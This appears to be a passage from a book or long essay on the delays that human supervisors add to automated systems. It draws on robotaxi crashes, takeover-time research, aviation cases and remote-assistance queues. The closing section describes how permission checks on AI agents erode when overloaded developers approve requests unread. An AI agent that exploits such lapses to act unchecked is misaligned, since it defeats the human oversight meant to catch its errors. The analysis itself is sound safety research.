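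The components can also run in sequence, as in the three-detector example, but starting with the quick one can lengthen the worst case. *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems* (Agrawal, Baruah and Burns, 2020) gives an example of a two-stage calculation that can start with a thorough program or a quick one. Starting with the thorough program guarantees an acceptable answer within 50 units of time. Starting with the quick program usually produces an acceptable answer within 30, but if the first result is poor, the second stage has to make up for it and the total can reach 60. If the deadline is 55, the designer has to start with the thorough program, although that is usually slower.

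When the two components run side by side, their outputs can conflict. Yu and colleagues say the car must arbitrate between them, and regard the conflict between slow reasoning and split-second control as unresolved. The quick controller has newer information, but the reasoning model may interpret the scene more accurately. If the controller always prevails, the warning about the child behind the ball has no effect, but if the model always prevails, its judgement from a second ago that the road was clear could cancel braking for someone who has just stepped out.

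A reasonable partial solution is to let either component make the car more cautious, but let neither remove the other's restrictions. Zhong and colleagues' design implements half of this rule, because the ranking can never approve a movement that the shield rejects. The rule does cause more false actions. Yu and colleagues note that a model may report a traffic light that doesn't exist, and the car would then stop for it on an open road. The car can limit the harm by slowing gently when only the model reports a hazard, and braking hard only when the quick controller also detects it.

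The rule doesn't help when neither action is clearly the cautious one. Suppose a car is merging onto a motorway when the quick controller selects braking and the reasoning model selects completing the merge. Braking may cause a collision from behind, and continuing may cause one from the side. The designer needs an estimate of both risks, and the car may have to compare them in less time than the model takes to produce one answer.

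### Cruise's pullover manoeuvre

Driverless cars commonly fall back on a minimal risk condition, often by pulling over. On 2 October 2023, pulling over made a crash in San Francisco much worse. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then began to pull over, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

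Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which mainly examined what the company had told regulators. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes in an appendix. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman met, but the software did not consider a collision between them |
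| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She entered the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, and the software classified this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stopped |
| 1.83 | It started to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to its video and audio |
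| 5.8 | The software responded to wheel slip by slowing the car |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stopped for good |

The robotaxi braked too late to avoid hitting the pedestrian, then started moving again too soon. Exponent found that it could have avoided the collision by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but it issued the brake command half a second later. After stopping, it waited only 0.05 seconds before moving again and dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

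According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. These errors together led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop. Koopman notes that Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a backup computer running the same software would probably have made the same decision. The dragging ended early only because the woman's legs made a wheel slip. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

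Pulling over was a poor choice of simple controller. To pull over safely, a car needs to know where it is, whether the way is clear and whether anyone is underneath it. This car's laser sensors had a poor view of the area right next to its body, where the woman was. Staying still requires much less information. The car had already stopped, and Koopman points out that the industry definition of a minimal risk condition requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

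Nothing required the robotaxi to move within 0.05 seconds. Remote staff connected about three seconds after it stopped and could see from the video that it had hit a pedestrian, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval to move again. The expected-cost rule supports this. If driving over a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, waiting a minute for someone to check is worthwhile whenever the chance that a person is trapped exceeds 1 in 10,000. The chance is far higher than that after a collision with a possible pedestrian.

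There are reasons to make a stopped car clear the road. Cruise's robotaxis had already caused friction with the city by obstructing emergency crews and traffic, and a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind. A car stopped on a level crossing may have to move before anyone can check underneath, because a train could be coming.

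## Measuring the delay a human supervisor adds

The three seconds that Cruise's remote staff needed to connect to the robotaxi were only the start of the response. Someone still had to look at the video, realise that a woman was under the car and tell the car to stay where it was. A designer who relies on a human supervisor has to plan for the whole sequence, but most published figures cover only part of it.

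### The parts of a response

One person's response has six parts:

| Part | What happens | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | The request reaches the person's screen, speaker or seat | Synchronised clocks at both ends |
| Noticing | The person looks up | An eye tracker records the first glance at the road |
| Understanding | The person works out what is wrong | They pause a simulator and ask what is around the car |
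| Deciding | The person chooses what to do | They estimate it from the gap between seeing the hazard and starting to move |
| Acting | Hands and feet reach the controls and use them | Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals |
| Regaining stable control | The person resolves the danger and drives normally again | The time until steering, lane position and distance to other cars settle |

Researchers can use instruments to measure directly when a person notices a problem and when they act, but not when they understand it or decide what to do. Pausing a simulator shows whether a driver understands the scene at that moment, but not when they came to understand it. To estimate that, researchers have to pause the simulator at different moments for different people.

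The parts also overlap, so adding up separate averages can overstate the total. For example, a driver may move a foot towards the brake while still working out what is wrong. Movement can also take longer than thinking. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) cite one of their own experiments, in which moving the arms from another task to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the request.

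### Why the first touch is a poor endpoint

Takeover time is the time a person needs to resume control after an automated system asks for it, but researchers disagree about when the person has resumed control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found two common endpoints in their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Some studies measure until the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as hands on the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

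Drivers return their hands to the wheel partly by reflex. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time to physical readiness hardly changed between easy and difficult situations, so it is weak evidence of whether the driver has understood the problem. A deliberate input is a better endpoint for measuring takeover time, but it still comes before the driver has dealt with the danger. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which some drivers could have good takeover times even though they did nothing to prevent the collision beyond pressing the brake.

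In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers in real traffic by 364 drivers of cars that steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision. They removed planned manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes, leaving 6,206 takeovers. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. The driver's first input and the return to manual control are therefore different moments, and a study has to state which one it uses to measure the delay.

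Wang and Zhou then looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system had switched off, so a measurement ending at the switch-off would have missed the most dangerous moment.

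This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because the gap was already shrinking and brakes take time to reverse that. The drivers also intervened without a request, so the data can't give a takeover time in the usual sense. But the 1.2 seconds is a useful warning to anyone planning a time budget that runs out at the driver's first input.

### What takeover-time studies found

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car when nothing was wrong. The drivers either read a newspaper or watched the system. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they were travelling at 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. The quickest to respond covered about 60 metres before taking control, and the slowest about 800.

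Drivers with a newspaper were slower and more variable as a group, but the slowest response seems to have come from someone who was only watching, since Jalopnik's *What You Can Do In The 26 Seconds* gives the range for distracted drivers as 3.17 to 20.99 seconds. With only 26 people, one person can set the upper end of the range. The requests also came every 30 to 45 seconds, so these drivers had plenty of practice, and someone who has not touched the wheel for an hour might well be slower.

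Two years later, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers varied more widely, since each of these times is a group average. Only five of the studies used a real car.

Much of the spread in takeover times comes from how much time drivers thought they had. In one experiment, people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave them a 60-second countdown and they took 19.8 seconds. Across all the studies, the average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable risk of collision. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before taking over, so a long takeover time doesn't prove that people need that long. Short times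 measured in emergencies are equally misleading for planned handovers. Eriksson warned that a lead time of about seven seconds, based on emergency studies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when nothing is wrong.

Comparisons within the same study give a clearer picture of what slows people down:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
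| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s faster |

The last row is based on five or fewer studies. Practice effects are a problem for the whole field, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Their averages probably understate the delay for a driver who faces a first real takeover after months without one. Older drivers were not consistently slower, perhaps because they take over promptly even when they don't have to.

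Liang and colleagues include a set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with average response times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, depending on the company. Responses in real cars can thus be faster than in simulators, but people in test cars are usually trained to watch the road, so I don't expect ordinary owners to match them.

Two papers seem to disagree about whether distraction slows takeovers. Both compared drivers who were holding a conversation, doing a memory task or doing nothing else, and both used an unexpected pedestrian and a crash as the events. *Steering through Time* (2026) reports the longest takeover times when a pedestrian appeared while drivers were in conversation, and attributes this to distraction. *When Context Dominates* (2026) found that the type of event significantly changed how long drivers took to carry out the takeover, but neither task did. The papers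 may have measured different things, but two of the significant differences in *Steering through Time* are between a pedestrian condition and a crash condition, so the type of event may explain them as well as the task does.

### The slowest drivers matter more than the average

When a car allows seven seconds for a takeover, the crashes come from drivers who take longer than that, so responding in two seconds instead of three makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues note that collision risk depends on the outliers, and that some accidents may involve responses beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep.

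A rough calculation shows how quickly the numbers add up. In the studies that reported both figures, the average takeover time was about 12% above the median, because a few slow drivers pull the average up. Suppose individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape with a long tail of high values, with that ratio and an average of 2.72 seconds. Half of all drivers then respond within 2.4 seconds, but the tail looks like this:

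| Takeover time | Share of drivers who take longer | Out of 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1 in 15 | 6,600 |
| 7 s | 1 in 73 | 1,400 |
| 10 s | 1 in 620 | 160 |

Suppose a better alarm makes the fastest half of these drivers respond half a second sooner. The average falls by a quarter of a second, but no number in the table changes. A camera that detects when a driver has fallen asleep might barely change the average but prevent many more crashes.

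The real tail of response times is probably worse than the studies show. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies leave out participants who never respond, so the averages omit the people who matter most. They also found that response times varied more in groups with a higher average (a correlation of 0.82), which makes the average a useful hint about the tail. But they warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

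Liang and colleagues list studies that recommend a takeover time budget of between 5 and 15 seconds, depending on the situation. In the studies with usable figures, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budget left another 6.00 seconds for regaining stable control. This buffer is more than twice as long as the takeover time, which is the part that most studies measure.

A longer time budget isn't always better, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a budget that varies with the driver and the traffic, calculated as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. That seems right in principle, but the car would have to predict which drivers will be slow, and if it mistook a slow driver for a fast one, that driver could get too little time.

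### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads without constant supervision. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before beginning a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop. It can begin sooner if it has a severe fault.

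Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time and within the range that researchers recommend. On the illustrative curve, about one driver in 620 would take longer than that. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study took more than 25 seconds to take over in a non-emergency.

The car keeps driving during the ten seconds it gives the driver to take over, and it must handle an imminent collision itself. If the driver is too slow, the car usually stops, which has its own risks on a motorway but is far better than having nobody in control. This fallback does more for safety than the length of the wait, because no practical wait would be long enough for a driver who is asleep or ill.

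The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres if it then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal limit for the fallback manoeuvre. For a known event such as a motorway exit, the system must therefore request a takeover about 520 metres ahead so that the car can stop in time if nobody responds. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

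Some cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars reached the limits of their steering systems. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Hardly anyone could respond in time, so a driver would have to be watching the road already and notice the problem without help.

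### Turning a delay into a cost

A takeover time in seconds doesn't show how much harm the delay does. To find out, investigators can replay the same event with and without the delay and compare the outcomes:

cost of the delay = average harm with the delay − average harm without it

Evaluators should repeat the measurement over many events and use the measured response times, including the slow ones. A fair comparison also counts the mistakes that the person prevents. Suppose that in 1,000 emergencies a machine would act wrongly 20 times, and that a human check catches 15 of those errors but makes 30 correct actions too late. If every failure does the same harm, the check makes things worse. The check would be worthwhile if the delay were short enough to make only five actions late.

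The best-known replay is of US Airways Flight 1549. On 15 January 2009, birds struck the Airbus A320 soon after it took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB investigated whether the aircraft could have reached a runway.

Pilots flew 20 attempts in an Airbus simulator, starting just before the loss of thrust. The NTSB discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. In the remaining 15, pilots who turned towards an airport at once landed successfully eight times. One run added 35 seconds for the crew to recognise the situation and decide what to do:

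| Destination | Delay before turning | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | None | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | None | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | None | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 35 s | 1 | 0 |

The last row is weak evidence that the delay matters. Two of the seven immediate attempts at the same runway also failed, so a single failure could have happened without any effect of the delay. The physics is stronger evidence. At about 200 knots, an aircraft flies 3.6 kilometres in 35 seconds. If it is heading away from the airport, it has to cover that distance again on the way back, and without engine thrust it can't replace the height and speed it uses.

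The immediate turns are an unrealistic comparison too. The simulator pilots had been fully briefed and knew that the engines were about to fail, while Sullenberger first had to find out what had happened. An investigator who leaves out this time will conclude that the crew missed an easy chance, but that chance existed only for someone who knew in advance what would happen. Even with that knowledge, the simulator pilots failed in nearly half of their attempts, and a failed attempt in the real aircraft could have ended in a densely populated city. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river offered the best chance of survival.

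A stronger experiment would repeat each route many times with different delays, such as 0, 10, 20 and 35 seconds. The results would show at what delay the chance of landing drops, and so how much a faster diagnosis would have helped.

### Five seconds for a collision warning

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend, calculated on the assumption that the pilot begins to respond within five seconds. If the instruction later changes, the assumed response time is within 2.5 seconds, since the pilot is already handling the controls.

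The assumed response delay affects how much separation the warning can provide. Suppose TCAS orders a climb 25 seconds before the aircraft would meet. The pilot responds after five seconds, accelerates upward at a quarter g, then climbs steadily at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft gains about 460 feet by the time the paths cross. If the pilot takes ten seconds to respond, it gains about 335 feet. Each extra second of delay reduces the gain by 25 feet. With 15 seconds' warning, the same five extra seconds would cut the gain from about 210 feet to 85.

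Pilots' measured responses fall well short of those assumed in the design of TCAS. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported how pilots had responded to TCAS instructions to climb recorded around Boston. Only 13% responded within five seconds and reached the expected rate of climb. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently than expected, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

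The other 87% were not all late, because a prompt but gentle climb also failed the test. Some pilots who did the opposite of the instruction could probably see the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to comply. Most such encounters would also have ended safely without any manoeuvre. Still, a safety calculation that assumes every pilot responds in five seconds describes a much better pilot than the typical one in these recordings. Boeing's assumptions about pilot responses on the 737 MAX had a similar weakness.

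Designers can test a system against the measured human responses, including those in the wrong direction, or they can remove the human step. Airbus has removed it on some aircraft, where the autopilot can follow TCAS instructions by itself. The pilot can still intervene, but the autopilot can start the manoeuvre without waiting for the pilot to respond.

### What robotaxi companies told Senator Markey

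For a remote supervisor, the signal delay is long enough to matter. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long their vehicles wait for remote help. He wanted average and worst-case times from the vehicle's request until a person begins to respond, and from the person's input until the vehicle acts. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* gives these one-way figures:

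| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Withheld | Withheld |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not listed |
| Tesla | Withheld | Withheld |
| Waymo | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 ms |

All seven companies also refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gave no latency because Aurora's trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. That is a good design requirement, but it doesn't justify withholding the latency, because a truck that often stops when help is slow creates other risks.

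Most of the figures cover less than Markey asked about. Waymo explains in its letter that its latency covers only the transmission of information, not the time to assign a request, review it and reply. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares the connection to the blink of an eye, which is fair for the network but leaves out most of the time the car waits for an answer. If the exchange takes five seconds, sending messages both ways accounts for 0.3 seconds from the US and 0.5 from abroad. Moving every operator to the US would save 0.2 seconds, and a clearer display might save more.

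Waymo's figures are also medians, so half of its messages take longer. May Mobility's worst case is about four times its typical latency, which suggests that the longest delays can be far above the median.

Markey's office cites research by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car moves 4.2 metres in that time. The office also acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. A remote driver, unlike a remote assistant, steers continuously, so a delay can cause the same growing swings as in the delayed steering experiments.

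A remote adviser might instead tell a stationary car which lane is open. The car plans its own path, checks for obstacles with its own sensors and can reject the advice. An extra 300 milliseconds of delay then makes little difference. Waymo also reports that its cars resolve most of their requests for help before anyone replies.

An operator's advice can become wrong before it reaches the vehicle. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAVQA*, define decision latency as the human response time plus the network delay, and give examples of questions whose answers change during it. A gap in traffic may be large enough for a left turn when the operator looks at it, but too small when the answer arrives. In three seconds, an approaching car at 50 km/h moves 42 metres. The researchers built a display that shows the operator how collision risk grows with the delay. In simulation, it reduced collisions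 by a factor of up to nine compared with a system that ignored latency, although the human delays were also simulated.

The acceptable delay therefore depends on the question. The answer to "Is this road closed?" will probably be the same a minute later, but the answer to "Can I go now?" may change within a second. A company could set an expiry time for each kind of question, rather than one latency limit for all remote advice, and have the car discard any answer that arrives after it expires.

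This also assumes that the car rejects bad advice, as all seven companies say theirs will. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information, so the car's own checks can fail to catch a human error. Markey's office asks whether latency contributed, but offers no evidence that it did.

The 300-millisecond finding is more relevant to Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Tesla withheld its latency. At 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. The low speed makes a severe crash less likely, but 1.3 metres is far enough to hit someone standing next to the car.

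According to Waymo's letter, an alert reaches its staff in about 100 milliseconds after a crash, but the car is designed to pull over whether or not they confirm. This avoids waiting for a person, but the car could drag someone trapped underneath, as a Cruise car did. Staff may take only seconds to reply on average, but the wait could be much longer when many cars ask for help at once.

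## When many machines wait for few supervisors

A remote assistant who answers in 20 seconds is quick enough for one stopped car. If a power cut stops hundreds of cars within a few minutes, most of them will wait far longer, even though each answer still takes 20 seconds.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can operate at once:

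fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long an operator then needs to get it working properly again. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can operate ten of them.

A designer who aims only for longer neglect times can make the robots worse. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its supervisor can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done. A more independent robot may need more elaborate instructions, which adds interaction time. Interaction time also grows with the number of robots, because the supervisor has to remember what each one was doing.

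The formula gives an upper limit, since it assumes that no robot ever waits for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of one minute reduces the fan-out in the example from 10 to 5.5. A machine may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help.

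Cummings and Mitchell measured two kinds of wait in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits for the operator to notice a problem averaged 264 seconds. Including these waits cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

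The software version with the worst result flagged upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is weak evidence. The larger finding, that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, is more convincing because it held at both low and high workloads.

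Robotaxis avoid much of that problem because the car itself asks for help, so the queue becomes the main source of delay.

### When requests arrive faster than answers

According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. The other figures in this example are illustrative. If each request takes 20 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 210 a minute:

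| Requests per minute | Share of time assistants are busy | Wait before an assistant is free |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 71% | Almost none |
| 200 | 95% | About 3.5 seconds on average |
| 300 | 100% | Over 4 minutes after ten minutes, and rising |

(The 3.5 seconds comes from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than others.)

If 300 requests arrive each minute and supervisors can handle 210, the queue grows by 90 every minute. After ten minutes, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 4.3 minutes (900 ÷ 210). A faster network would shorten that wait by only a fraction of a second.

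The delays also outlast the surge. If requests drop back to 150 a minute, the assistants can reduce the backlog by only 60 a minute, so they need another 15 minutes to clear it. An emergency may make each request harder as well. At 30 seconds per answer, the same staff could handle only 140 a minute, so the queue would grow even at the earlier rate of 150.

Staffing for average demand works only if the cars need help at unrelated times. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, evenly spread, about 13 requests arrive each minute, enough to keep four or five assistants busy. But if a blackout makes all 800 cars ask within a few seconds, the last one waits almost four minutes, even with all 70 assistants working. Voting systems fail for a similar reason when their sensors share a fault.

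Keeping up with 300 requests a minute would take at least 100 assistants, all of them constantly busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that limit would take 143 assistants. If the company instead made a third of the requests unnecessary, the existing 70 assistants could keep up, though they would have little time to rest.

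### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars.

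Waymo and the city later gave separate accounts to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo's account is in its filing (Waymo, 2026), and the city's is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA wrote with the city's emergency services.

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Cars cross dark signals without notable problems | |
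| 2:20 pm | | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Some cars start returning to depots because Waymo's own buildings have lost power | Dispatchers start calling Waymo's emergency hotline |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down | |
| 5:14 pm | | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way |
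| 5:28 pm | | Staff call the hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:43 pm | | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Staff call again to ask when help will reach the ambulance |
| 6–8 pm | | Reports of robotaxi problems reach their peak |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer among the 829 cars it had driving in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, someone had to collect it. Waymo says the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other causes. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings probably involved no long wait.

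The city emphasises the effects on emergency services. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a stopped robotaxi held up one public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 pm, the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive directly about the blocked fire crew, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

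The two accounts are mostly consistent, but they differ on how often emergency crews had to move cars themselves. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city documented at least four incidents. The city identified 42 robotaxi incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It acknowledges, however, that it can't easily separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut.

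Many cars stopped more than once, so the 1,593 stops involved fewer cars than some descriptions suggest. A summary from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to come from the number of stops.

The blackout overloaded both the remote assistants and the hotline staff, so cars waited for the assistants while dispatchers trying to get those cars moved waited for the hotline. The hotline had already failed on a smaller scale on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company then too.

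In Fortune (2025), Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him, since Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests surged. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it did not cancel trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. That is a good rule for a single delayed trip, but during a surge every car still on the road can add to the queue. Suspending the service also doesn't clear the streets at once, which may be why the reports peaked afterwards.

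The delay was much more harmful because of where the cars waited. A car that waits at the kerb for five minutes inconveniences its passenger, but one that waits in a junction can also hold up an ambulance and other robotaxis. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* notes that some robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. It also speculates that poor sorting of requests could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. In the illustrative queue, a car blocking an ambulance would wait more than four minutes if requests were handled first-come, first-served, but only seconds if it went to the front.

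### What Waymo changed

Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so its staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a whole region as having a power cut. Cars that receive this information don't need to contact an assistant at dark signals, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The company also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems.

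Marking the region without power is probably the most useful change. Staff can confirm the power cut once instead of answering the same question at every junction, so the number of requests no longer grows with the number of cars. But cars learn from the message only why the lights are dark, so each one still has to judge whether the cross traffic will stop. A mistaken message could also affect hundreds of cars at once.

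A more general solution is for the car to take the length of the queue into account when deciding whether to request confirmation. A five-second wait is worthwhile even when the car's confidence is fairly high, but if the wait will be five minutes, the car should request confirmation only when its confidence is low, and should wait somewhere harmless where possible. It should receive an estimate of the wait before it enters the junction, because it has fewer safe places to stop afterwards.

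Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Waymo now has enough staff. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose the ratio of assistants to cars, how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity. A city supervisor compared the dispatchers' wait of nearly an hour with the 30-second limit in state law.

On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. One cause had again stopped several cars at once, but this time it was flooding rather than dark traffic lights, so a message about a power cut would not have helped. Slow remote assistance may have played no part.

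### A human answer can be wrong

More staff would shorten the queue, but a quick answer is useful only if it is correct. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

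The car was already in a safe state until the human assistant's wrong answer took it out. The assistant worked in Michigan, so a slow overseas connection probably doesn't explain the error. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence, but by its own account only Waymo's overseas assistants may hold a foreign licence instead. It is at least as plausible that the assistant simply misread the scene.

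A car can reduce such errors by combining the answer with its own evidence. Suppose it is 90% sure that the bus has active signals, and assistants give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After the assistant answers no, the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

That chance is far too high for driving past children. If the car's own estimate had been only 50%, the same answer would have lowered the chance to 2%. When the car's estimate strongly conflicts with the assistant's answer, the car should stay where it is and send the question to a second person, because waiting a little longer behind a school bus does very little harm.

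### AI agents that ask permission

AI agents can create the same kind of queue. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by editing files and running commands. Many agents ask their user for permission before some of these steps. Suppose an agent asks every three minutes and each request takes 30 seconds to check properly. The fan-out is six, ignoring waiting time. A developer running ten agents would receive 200 requests an hour, which would take 100 minutes to check.

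The robotaxis waited when their assistants fell behind. A developer who falls behind can instead approve agents' requests without reading them. This clears the queue and keeps the agents working, but the check no longer provides any protection, and the overload is much harder to see.

Surveys suggest that developers often approve agents' actions without close review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved actions this way, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

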